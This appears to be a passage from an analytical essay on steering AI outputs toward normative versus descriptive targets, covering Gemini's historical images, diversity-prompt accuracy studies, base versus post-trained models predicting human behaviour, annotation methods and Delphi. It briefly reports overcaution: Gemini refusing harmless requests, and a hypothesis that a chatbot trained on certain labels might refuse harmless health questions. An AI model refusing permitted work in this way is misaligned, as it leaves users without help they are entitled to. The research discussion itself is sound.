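Steering can do more damage when an output is supposed to depict real people or predict what they will do. Adding more women to stories about imaginary workers doesn't misrepresent any actual person. But a steered picture of a historical event may show the wrong people, and a steered model that researchers use in place of survey respondents may give answers that real respondents wouldn't give.

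### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, users found that Gemini's image generator was drawing Black Vikings and Asian Nazis, although nobody had asked for them. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that major media soon covered the story and that Google suspended the service. In a blog post that month, Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It said the model had also become too cautious and was refusing some harmless requests.

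On this account, the historical pictures were a specification failure. The generator produced the range of people it was tuned to produce, but a range was the wrong target for those requests. A developer can reasonably vary the doctors in generated pictures, because a user who asks for a doctor usually has no particular one in mind, but a user who asks for soldiers of the Third Reich wants to see people like those who existed. Showing more members of a group as Nazis also doesn't obviously help that group.

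### The cost of a diversity instruction

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much such steering reduces the accuracy of historical images. They couldn't test Gemini because Google had paused its generation of images of people. Each of their 756 test cases names a historical event, a kind of participant, and either the racial groups or the sexes that took part. GPT-4o proposed the events and used Wikipedia passages to label who took part. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

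The researchers asked two image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the openly available Stable Diffusion 2.0, to draw the participants' faces. They then repeated the requests with an instruction to be diverse, worded in two ways. The program FairFace sorted the faces into seven racial groups or two sexes, and the researchers gave each picture credit for every group it correctly included or left out, according to the historical record.

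The table gives DALL-E 3's results for one wording, which told it that anyone could be a participant irrespective of sex or race.

| DALL-E 3's pictures | No instruction | Diversity instruction | Instruction plus facts from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial groups correctly included or left out | 64.9% | 56.4% | 69.5% |
| Racial groups beyond the true number | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Sexes correctly included or left out | 78.4% | 69.7% | 79.3% |

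Without the instruction, each DALL-E 3 picture was already wrong about two or three of the seven racial groups. The instruction lowered the average number right from about 4.5 to 3.9. Stable Diffusion's accuracy on race fell less, by three to five percentage points depending on the wording.

Some of the errors may come from the classifier. When Huang and colleagues checked FairFace on 100 generated images, it misclassified the race of about 20% of faces. If a picture shows ten white people and the classifier has a 20% chance of misclassifying each one, there is an 89% chance that it reports at least one group that isn't there. The comparison between columns is more reliable than the absolute scores because the same classifier labeled all the pictures.

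The paper's headline figure, a 182% rise in divergence from true diversity when diversity instructions were added, is larger than anything in the table. It matches DALL-E 3's results alone and is the average of a 57% rise for race and a 307% rise for sex, where the starting value was only about 5% of the scale. The paper's figures for the other wording probably contain a copying error, since DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion have identical scores for sex on all four measures. Leaving that wording out hardly changes the result.

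More diversity didn't always reduce accuracy. The instruction made DALL-E 3's pictures more racially diverse in 55% of the race cases, and accuracy fell in 64% of those. In the rest, accuracy didn't measurably fall, perhaps because the real participants were more diverse than DALL-E 3's original pictures of them.

The last column of the table shows accuracy recovering while the diversity instruction stayed in place. Before each request, a language model read Wikipedia passages about who took part and added the relevant facts to the prompt. This is encouraging, but the researchers found the passages by the same procedure they had used to label the test cases, so the generator received something close to the correct answers. When the participants were all alike, the added facts also overrode the diversity instruction. The method therefore gives accuracy priority in pictures of history, which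 seems right, but it doesn't really reconcile accuracy with diversity.

Merely asking the language model to think step by step before writing the prompt worked less reliably. In some cases, the model correctly inferred that only men had taken part in an event, then wrote a plan to add women anyway.

### A conflict that follows from the definitions

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that factuality and fairness trade off. They collected 19 American statistics, such as income, life expectancy and crime rates, broken down by sex and race. In their "objective" questions, they ask the model which group has the highest or lowest value. In their "subjective" questions, they describe a situation, such as a security guard wondering which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted, and ask the model to pick one. The four people differ only in name, age, sex and race, so the researchers want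 the model to choose at random.

The factuality score is the share of correct answers. Part of the fairness score is entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, scaled here from 0 (the same group every time) to 1 (every group equally often).

Suppose a model answers a question about k groups many times and gives the correct group a share a of the time. Its answers are as even as they can be if it divides the remaining 1 − a equally among the other k − 1 groups. The entropy score can therefore be at most

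[−a ln a − (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / ln k.

With four groups, the limit is 1 when the model is right 25% of the time, 0.90 at 50%, 0.60 at 75% and 0 at 100%. Averaging over many questions doesn't raise the limit. The curve bends downwards, so a mixture of accurate and inaccurate answers can't exceed the limit for their average accuracy.

The algebra is correct, but the result follows entirely from the definitions. Factuality here means giving one answer and entropy means giving different answers, so no model could score perfectly on both. If Asian Americans have the highest life expectancy, a model that says so every time gets an entropy score of zero, though it is hard to see whom it has treated unfairly. Huang and colleagues themselves don't expect high fairness scores on the objective questions.

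A model can do well on both accuracy and fairness if each score applies only to the questions it suits. GPT-4o answered 96% of the objective questions about sex correctly and 55% of those about race, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. Its fairness score on the subjective questions was 0.97 out of 1. All six language models scored at least that high for fairness, so they were weaker on the statistics. The four image generators scored close to chance on the objective questions, but no portrait is a correct response to a request for a person "representing" the highest poverty rate.

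The full fairness score has a different fault. It combines entropy with a measure of whether a model gives the same mix of answers when asked for the "highest" and the "lowest", and a perfect result on either gives a perfect total. An image generator that drew a white man for every request would therefore count as perfectly fair, because its mix of answers would never change.

Huang and colleagues also call it a cognitive error to rely on group statistics in the subjective questions. When the prompt included the relevant statistics and asked for the highest, GPT-4o chose a person from the race with the highest rate about 50% of the time, twice what chance would give. But if one group's rate is higher and nobody knows anything else about the four people, the statistic changes the odds. The reason to ignore it is moral, like the objection to the guest who mistook a Black club member for staff.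 Random choice may not be the best response either, since a security guard with no evidence shouldn't pick anyone.

### Image generators that draw too many men

A generator with little steering can also misdescribe the world, so these results alone don't show that developers should steer less. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 13 commercial image generators in July 2025 with 75 requests for a person at work, none of which mentioned the person's sex. A language model labeled whether each of the 965 pictures showed a man, and its labels matched a human's on 135 of the 140 pictures that the human also checked.

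| Professions | Men in the American workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 25 stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| 25 not associated with either sex | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| 25 stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

The generators drew too many men in both stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions, and a general tendency to draw men accounts for much of the pattern. Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes, which is right about the male professions, and the gap between the top and bottom rows grew from 64 percentage points to about 70. But the excess of men in the female professions goes against the stereotype.

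The evidence has some weaknesses. Contreras works for Aymara, the company whose testing software the study used. The study took its workforce figures from four language models that looked them up, using the median of their answers, even though governments publish these statistics. Each generator also drew only one picture per request, so the study can't show whether repeated requests for a plumber, for example, would produce both men and women.

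Even so, an excess of men of 12 to 18 points in two of the three rows is too large to dismiss. The stories that language models write have an excess of women instead. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o put too few men in its stories, while GPT Image 1 put men in two-thirds of its pictures, though the two studies used different occupations.

Men's share ranged from 47% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73% for Recraft V3. Contreras attributes such differences to design choices. That is plausible, but Contreras had no access to the generators' training and so can't separate the effects of steering from those of different training pictures. Whatever the cause, lowering men's share in pictures of the male professions from 93% to 81% would make the pictures describe the workforce more accurately.

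### Base models and their partners in games

Developers rarely intend chatbots to predict what people will do, but social scientists increasingly use them that way. They ask a model to act as a voter, a shopper or a participant in an experiment, and treat its answers as evidence about people.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether post-training makes models worse at this. They assembled 120 pairs from 23 model families, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The models then predicted 10,050 decisions that real people had made in four kinds of game with repeated interaction:

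- bargaining, where players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round (1,788 decisions)
- persuasion, where a buyer decides in each of 20 rounds whether to buy, after a message from a seller who profits from every sale (3,180)
- negotiation over the price of a single item, with the option of walking away to another trader (1,182)
- ten rounds of one of two simple "matrix" games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes (3,900)

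For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and everything that had happened so far, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject". They correlated these probabilities with what the people did. Within each pair, the model with the higher correlation won.

They ran the same comparison in two settings without repeated interaction. One used about 93,000 decisions from 2,416 matrix games that people played only once. The other used 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 and otherwise $2, or an 80% chance of $7 and otherwise $1.

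| Setting | Pairs won by the base model | Pairs won by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. Post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 in the one-shot games, with a majority in all 12 types of game, and by 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries.

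The 9.7 figure depends partly on which pairs Shapira and colleagues counted. They left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. These rules removed about half of the 480 comparisons. With every pair included, base models lead 380 to 100, and they stayed ahead under every other threshold the researchers tried. But the pairs aren't independent. Alibaba's Qwen models supplied 97 of the 235 remaining comparisons, so the paper's tiny p-values overstate the certainty.

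The base models were not especially good either. Their correlations with what people did in bargaining were mostly below 0.45, which would account for at most a fifth of the variation. Some of the post-trained versions did much worse than guessing. Meta's Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.35 in its base version and −0.36 after post-training, so the post-trained version tended to expect acceptance where people refused.

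### Two meanings of "normative"

Shapira and colleagues attribute the results to a "normative bias". They argue that post-training rewards answers that raters approve of, so the model learns to predict behaviour that people endorse rather than how they actually behave. This bias helps the model predict single-round games, where people act roughly as theory prescribes. It makes predictions worse over many rounds, because people then bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other player has treated them.

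Their best evidence is that the same reversal appears within the repeated games. In the first round of bargaining, before there was any history, post-trained models won 61 to 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Post-trained models also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), but those margins are small enough that they could be due to chance.

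In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. The average for base models was 0.28. People's own choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, so moving towards it made predictions more accurate.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "normative" can mean either the game-theoretic solution or the behaviour that raters approve of. Raters are supposed to favour fair and cooperative answers, but the equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to defect, so a model that has moved towards the equilibrium has moved away from cooperation. The one-shot results therefore support the claim that post-trained models predict textbook answers, but provide little evidence about whether they predict behaviour that raters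 would approve of. The wins and losses in the repeated games can't settle this either, since a low correlation could come from expecting too much fairness or from some other mistake.

### Other explanations for the reversal

Base models still won when Shapira and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same format, by 5.0 to 1 in plain text and 5.3 to 1 in the chat layout, which base models had never been trained on. Format could otherwise have explained the result, because the base models had originally received plain text and the post-trained models had received the chat layout they were trained on.

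Base models won 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation even when the prompt told the models to predict what a human participant had decided. Describing the participant as selfish, emotional or inexperienced made no real difference. These results are evidence against the explanation that post-trained models lose because they answer for themselves instead of predicting someone else. Post-training is also unlikely to have damaged the models in general, since the post-trained models won on the one-shot games and lotteries.

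Pattern continuation could explain much of the base models' lead in persuasion and the matrix games, but it fits bargaining and negotiation less well, and their lead was greatest there. The lead begins in the second round, when there is first a pattern to continue. A buyer who has bought five times running will probably buy again, and predicting this requires no theory of reputation. In bargaining and negotiation, however, accepting an offer ends the game, so everyone still playing has refused every offer so far. A model that simply repeated the last decision would predict refusal each time, and its predictions would have no correlation with what people did.

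Overconfidence, a common result of post-training, can also weaken a correlation. But it wouldn't normally turn a correlation of 0.35 into −0.36, and it should also have hurt post-trained models in the first round of bargaining.

Familiarity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Textbooks and articles discuss one-shot matrix games at length, but no textbook contains the conversation that two players had in round six. Shapira and colleagues accept that post-training may reinforce textbook answers. On that view, the models became more likely to give the standard answers to well-known problems, without acquiring a general preference for how people ought to behave.

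The finding that base models predict repeated play better looks solid for the models in the study, but the reason for it is still unsettled. The base models' lead tended to grow with model size, but the largest models tested had only about 72 billion parameters. Companies don't publish the base versions of their leading chatbots, so outsiders can't run the same test on those models.

### The first number that comes to mind

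If post-training pulled models towards an ideal, the pull should also show up in simple answers. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) looked for it in *Exploring Value Biases*, using a method from psychology. Studies suggest that what first comes to people's minds is a mixture of what is typical and what is good. When asked how much television someone watches, for example, people tend to name a figure between the average and what they consider ideal.

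The researchers asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind in 36 categories, ten times each. With the temperature at zero, GPT-4 put average television viewing at 3.5 hours a day and the ideal at 2, and gave 2.5 as its first number. In the main experiment, at a higher temperature, the first number fell on the ideal side of the average in 24 of the 36 categories. A result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

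However, most of the first numbers were close to 3, whatever the question. GPT-4 gave 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day, after putting the average at 2,400, and 3.35 for the percentage of students who cheat in an exam, after putting the average at 67. In most categories the ideal is lower than the average and often zero, as it is for lies and cheating, so a small number will usually fall on the ideal side of the average. By the paper's figures, a program that answered 3 to every question would have scored 26 out of 36, better than GPT-4. The experiment is therefore no evidence of a pull towards the ideal.

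A second experiment avoids the problem with an invented hobby called "glubbing". The prompt listed how many hours a week each of 100 people spent glubbing, about 45 on average, and graded each figure. In one version, more hours earned better grades and doctors recommended glubbing. In another, fewer hours earned better grades. GPT-4 estimated the average accurately in both versions, but when asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave answers shifted towards the better grades.

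This is better evidence that a model can report a frequency correctly and still answer with something closer to an ideal. But a reader of that prompt might reasonably take it as a request to recommend a number. The experiment also can't show that steering caused the shift. GPT-4 had been through post-training, but a model could learn the same habit from human writing, if people write the way they answer psychologists' questions.

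### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

A cleaner test is to tell a model exactly which distribution to follow. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that GPT-4o, when told to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, answered A in all 200 trials. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The model evidently used the percentages only to pick the more likely answer.

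Raising the temperature wouldn't have fixed this, because GPT-4o favored the likelier answer so strongly that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's highest setting is 2. Asking GPT-4o for a random number first didn't help either, because its picks weren't random. When asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of trials.

The study measures error as the share of answers that would have to change for the results to match the target. GPT-4o's average error over five targets was 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time, and none of seven reworded prompts brought the error below 0.43. When the researchers asked it to state the probabilities, or to write a list of answers in the right proportions, the error was 0.03.

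Post-training makes the sampling worse. These are average errors for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five targets:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were poor samplers too, and all three failed on both of the harder targets with five options. In OLMo 2, whose developer released the model from every training stage, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after training with rewards on checkable tasks. Extra training as such didn't cause the rise, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained much further on code, but not on following instructions, had an error of 0.17.

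The base and post-trained models received different prompts, which could have affected these comparisons. So the researchers also kept the prompt fixed and added the difference between the two models' parameters to the base Qwen2.5 model in steps. The error was 0.20 with none of the difference added, 0.29 with half of it, and 0.46 with all of it.

### What steering does to knowledge

This suggests that steering may change a model's outputs more than its knowledge. That is true almost by definition when the steering is done by prompt, because a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Without an instruction to be diverse, DALL-E 3 produces the same kind of pictures as before. The debiasing prompts that led models to give answers that contradicted real differences between the sexes in an occupation also left the parameters unchanged. Post-training alters the parameters, so it could erase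 knowledge, but whether it does is an empirical question.

GPT-4o's error of 0.03 is weak evidence on that question, because the prompt stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. The researchers' test with opinion polls is more informative. They took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, with a prompt describing each person's age, sex, race, education, income and party. The average error against the real results was 0.46. When they instead asked GPT-4o how the public's answers would divide, the error fell to 0.22.

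The simulated public failed because its members' answers hardly varied. In repeated trials, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer all 50 times. Varying the question wording and the order of the options between simulated people reduced the error to 0.36, but matching the simulated people to the actual respondents didn't help.

GPT-4o thus had more information about public opinion than its answers in character revealed. An error of 0.22 is still large, since it means more than a fifth of the answers were misplaced. Nobody outside OpenAI can test GPT-4o's base version on the same questions, so the poll test can't show whether post-training removed any knowledge.

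Shapira and colleagues claim that their post-trained models also kept the relevant knowledge, because they did better on one-shot games and lotteries. But that doesn't show that the models retained knowledge outside those tasks, such as how people retaliate in round six. Asking the models what percentage of people would accept a given offer would be a better test than asking for a single decision, because it improved GPT-4o's results on the polls so much.

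If a model knows the proportions, a developer can repair the loss fairly easily by asking it for the percentages and having ordinary software make the random draws. For the 100 stories, the software would pick a woman with a probability of 15% each time and put the character's sex in the request. This needs no retraining, but the developer has to know in advance that sex is a feature worth controlling. It would not restore variety in the characters' age, race or temperament, or in anything else that had become less varied without anyone noticing.

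## Normative targets learned from people's judgements

A developer who wants half of 100 stories to be about women can state that target as a number. She can't do that for a target like "no hateful posts", so she will usually ask people to judge many examples and train a model to predict their answers. The model's target is then descriptive, because its outputs count as right if they match those answers, even if the people judged badly. If she asks different people or a different question, she gets a different target.

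### A dog that looks aggressive

A developer might be asked to write software that checks photographs of tenants' pets for an apartment building that bars aggressive-looking dogs. She could ask people whether each dog looks aggressive and then apply the rule herself, or she could show people the rule and ask whether each dog breaks it. Logically, both methods should give the same result.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label items differently when they report facts than when they judge whether a rule was broken. The researchers wrote four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, pets in apartments and comments on a forum, and each code banned three features. The pet code, for example, barred dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each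 code, and 20 people from each of two groups labeled each item. One group never saw the rule and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. The other group read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer. The 3,373 participants lived in the United States and Canada and took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

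The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. On average, the share of people whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and pets, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals and 3.5% of comments. It was significant for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

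A gap of this size can change a decision. If 11 of 20 people say a dog looks aggressive but only 8 of 20 say it breaks the rule, a building that follows the majority will bar the dog if it uses the factual labels and admit it if it uses the normative ones. The researchers chose items that arguably had at least one banned feature, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs, where more cases are clear.

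Missing context doesn't explain the gap. Another group answered the factual questions knowing what kind of setting they concerned, and their answers still differed from those of people who judged violations. Combining three answers could explain some of the gap, since someone who wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time will flag about 14% of harmless dogs. But people who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, although they may have chosen features to fit their judgement.

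Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh mistakes differently when a mistake could harm someone. Wrongly calling a gentle dog aggressive only misdescribes it, but ruling against the dog may deprive a tenant of her pet. As with Jeffrey's vaccine, a worse mistake calls for a higher threshold. If a wrong ban is twice as bad as a wrong admission, the person judging should rule against a dog only if it is more than 67% likely to be aggressive. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but if it is correct, a defender of the separation view could keep the factual labels and raise the threshold. Balagopalan and colleagues doubt that judgement divides so neatly into finding facts and applying a rule, because variation in people's factual answers did not closely match variation in their judgements.

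The researchers also trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them on new items that people had judged against the rules. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations that people hadn't found. The loss of accuracy was comparable to the loss from adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to rule labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, though performance on comments varied a lot.

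These tests assume that the people who judged violations were right. That makes sense if the software is meant to enforce the building's rule as people would. But the rule contains no exception for close calls, and a neighbour who fears dogs could say that the lenient judges failed to apply it. Balagopalan and colleagues accept that the correct way to exercise such judgement is an open question. Their experiment shows that a developer can't substitute one kind of label for the other, but it doesn't show that the lenient labels are correct.

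In *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, Zewe suggests that models trained on factual labels could also lead to higher bail or longer sentences. This doesn't follow for a tool like COMPAS, which predicts arrests rather than annotators' answers.

### Whose standard the annotator applies

The building's management also has to decide who defines "aggressive". *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to instruct annotators, the people who label data. They can be asked for their own views (descriptive annotation) or asked to apply one view that the dataset's creators have set out in written guidelines (prescriptive annotation).

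To compare the methods, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators, who labeled each post as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

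Fleiss' kappa is 0 if annotators agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. One of the two labels was much more common, so the annotators who gave personal views would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, which makes their actual agreement of 74% low. A short definition didn't help, and the annotators who received one seem to have relied on their own views instead.

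The personal answers are useful as a survey. Earlier studies of this kind found, for instance, that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely to call a comment toxic. But a developer who reduces such answers to a majority vote discards the minority views that make the survey informative. A company that wants software to apply its content policy needs the labels made with guidelines. Disagreement about those labels means that an annotator made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear, whereas disagreement in a survey may reflect different beliefs.

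High agreement among annotators doesn't show that the guidelines are good, since 20 annotators can apply a bad rule consistently. The advantage of guidelines is that outsiders can read and criticise them. But *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied to each item, so nobody can later trace a label back to a specific guideline.

Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of these methods as factual, because neither asks anyone to rule on a violation. A developer therefore has two separate choices to make, about the standard and about the question:

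| | Annotator's own standard | Written standard |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | Does this dog look aggressive to you? | Is this dog baring its teeth or lunging? |
| Question about a ruling | Would you bar this dog? | Does this dog break the building's rule? |

### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that gave moral judgements on situations that users typed in. For example, it judged that helping a friend was good and that helping a friend spread fake news was bad. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements from crowd workers, and in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) they describe it as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right and wrong. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), they add that they don't necessarily endorse the judgements, which came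 mainly from educated white Americans.

The public treated Delphi as an adviser and soon found faults. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labelled spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's own children as wasteful but spending $15 million as okay. Users also got racist and sexist answers from it. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

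Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that it is wrong to call Delphi descriptive. Its output "It's wrong" is a moral judgement about an action, not a report that people condemn it, as a survey would provide. They think any model that generates moral judgements creates and reinforces norms. They also note that conflicting opinions are valuable in a survey but a defect in a moral code, so the diversity that Jiang and colleagues count as a strength of the data becomes a weakness once the model gives verdicts.

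Descriptions of Delphi's accuracy show how easily agreement with people's judgements can be confused with correctness. Delphi's outputs matched the crowd workers' labels for 92.8% of new examples. In their earlier paper, Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi predicted "the correct judgment" that often, but in the later one they write only that it matched the workers' labels. Talat, Blix and colleagues observe in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that Delphi's creators also used their own judgement to mark some outputs as "approximately correct". One of these outputs told pregnant women not to drink coffee, a medical question on which doctors disagree.

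Jiang and colleagues' test for bias also departs from a purely descriptive target. They gave Delphi 8,094 statements, such as that poor people have the right to own property. They assumed that everyone has all the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so they counted every disagreement as a bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, but with only 0.2% when they changed "have" to "should have". Jiang and colleagues see a tension between the current world and an ideal one. The first wording is ambiguous, because someone who denies that poor people have a right may mean only that their government doesn't respect it. Both wordings compare Delphi with the Declaration rather than with what its annotators would have said. The test is a reasonable check on a model that gives advice, but an accurate descriptive model of people who reject some of those rights ought to fail it.

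### From "most annotators say it is wrong" to "it is wrong"

One defence of Delphi, that it only predicts what people would say, works for a researcher who uses it to forecast survey answers, so Talat and colleagues' claim about all such models seems too strong. But the defence works badly for a website that gives yes-or-no answers to people asking whether they may do something. Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story-writing program, where its predictions served as a standard for the stories.

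A developer could make the output descriptive in form as well. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 625,000 judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes and kept the distribution of opinions on each. A model trained on such data could predict that 70% of these people would call an action wrong, and the user could decide what follows from that.

To conclude that the action is wrong, she needs a further premise linking the annotators' opinions to what is wrong. The simplest is that "wrong" means "condemned by most people in the group". But this would make slavery permissible wherever most people approved of it, and make its early opponents mistaken by definition. She would also need a reason to count crowd workers as the relevant group.

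Another premise is that people are fairly reliable judges, so a majority of them is probably right. If 101 people judge independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time when each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Talat and colleagues mention a contest in which the average of many guesses came very close to an ox's weight. They argue that someone could weigh the ox, but nobody can check a moral answer that way. They also point to prejudice against Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. A shared prejudice undermines both the assumption that each person is reliable and the assumption that their errors are independent.

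Moral opinions may still count as evidence despite that reply. Nearly everyone condemns torturing children for fun, and most people would trust that judgement more than any theory that contradicted it. The philosopher John Rawls, whose work Jiang and colleagues cite, came to think that ethics should use considered judgements to test principles and principles to correct judgements. On this view, a majority's opinion is a starting point that argument can overturn. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi supplies only the judgements, and they experimented with a version that adds explicit moral rules.

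A premise about authority can also fill the gap. If the residents of the apartment building vote to ban large dogs, keeping one is against the rules even if the ban is foolish. The residents agreed to be bound by the vote and can campaign to reverse it. But nobody elected Delphi's annotators, and people who dislike Delphi's answers have no comparable way to change them. Talat and colleagues call a model of this kind "populism without democracy".

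### What a preference between two answers records

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they train on preferences. A scoring model predicts which of two answers raters will call better, and its predictions become the standard for the chatbot.

The word "better" does not specify what the raters are judging. Suppose a rater compares two stories about a worker in the imaginary occupation and picks the one about a woman.

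| Question to the rater | What her choice records |
|---|---|
| Which story did you enjoy more? | Her taste |
| Which story should a chatbot write? | What she approves of |
| Which story follows our guidelines better? | Her reading of a rule |
| Which story is more typical of the occupation? | Her belief about the workforce |

In each case, the dataset may record only that she chose that story, and she may have chosen it for its plot. A developer who fits a model to her taste and calls the result "values" has misspecified the target, even if the model predicts her choices perfectly. The same ambiguity affects Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that post-trained models predict behaviour people endorse, since raters who chose the more enjoyable answer were not endorsing anything.

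Balagopalan and colleagues' results suggest that raters' answers will depend on which question they are asked, even when the questions seem equivalent. Röttger and colleagues' work suggests that raters without detailed guidelines will apply their own standards. Neither study used pairs of chatbot answers, so both points are inferences from similar tasks.

The choice of raters matters as much as the question they are asked. A common method sets the difference between two rewards to the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one text to the other. If 60% of raters prefer the story about a woman, the difference is ln(60/40), or 0.41. With β at 0.5, the best possible model would then write 28 stories about women in 100, up from 15. If 80% prefer it, the model would write 74. A company could move from one result to the other just by hiring different raters.

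A 60% majority can also hide a division between groups. Half of the raters might come from a group in which 80% prefer the story about a woman, and half from a group in which 40% do. The single reward would match neither group's preferences. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports the related criticism that attempts to train ethical language models mix conflicting views without making explicit which values they encode.

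Delphi shows how a model can go wrong when its raters come from a narrow group. It classed eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, though people there consider it unclean and offensive. The answer may well have accurately described what Delphi's American annotators would have said.

Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers publish the exact prompts they gave annotators. For preference data, outsiders would also need to know who the raters were and how often they disagreed.

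### Training to a written document

A developer can instead write down how the chatbot should behave and ask judges which of two answers fits the document better. This is prescriptive annotation applied to a chatbot, with the same advantage that people outside the company can read the standard and object to it. Even so, the labels describe how particular judges applied the document.

A more detailed document constrains those judges more. In the hate-speech experiment, annotators given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal views. If a document says only that stories should treat women and men fairly, a judge who wants 15 women in 100 stories and a judge who wants 50 can each claim to be following it. A document that specified an even split would prevent this, but its writers would have to foresee the question.

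The judge can also be another language model, which may apply the document more consistently than a crowd would. But the model learned how to apply "fairly" from its training text and post-training, so the opinions of writers and raters still influence the result.

The wording of the question matters here too. Suppose the document forbids personal medical advice. As happened with the dogs, a judge asked whether an answer contains such advice may flag more answers than a judge asked whether it breaks the rule, even though both have the same document. A chatbot trained on the first judge's factual labels might then refuse harmless questions about health.

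Developers could find such problems more easily if each judge cited the clause she relied on, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* proposes for annotation in general. If 74 out of 100 stories by the finished chatbot were then about women, the developers could check whether the judges had cited a clause about the sex of characters or had preferred those stories for some other reason.

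## Who is entitled to choose the target

Someone has to decide how many of the characters a chatbot invents should be women. In practice, paid annotators often decide, because a model learns what they prefer, but nobody gave them that authority. The developer, the user, the people a model affects, the public and the state all have better claims to it, though each claim faces serious objections.

### Developers and users

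The developer is responsible for what her product does, and it would be unfair to blame her for someone else's choice. Her knowledge of the model and its sampling settings helps her hit a target, but it doesn't tell her whether to aim for 15 women in 100 stories or 50. Her choice also reaches a very large audience. If one novelist writes only about men, readers can turn to others, but a handful of chatbots write for much of the public.

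The user's claim to choose the target rests on autonomy. If she wants a story about a woman who mends roofs, the developer has no obvious right to change the character. The claim is weaker when the output affects somebody else. A landlord who screens tenants with a model is also a user, but his autonomy doesn't entitle him to a target that excludes Black families. Users also leave a lot unspecified, so someone who asks for "a story about a worker" gets whatever default the developer has set.

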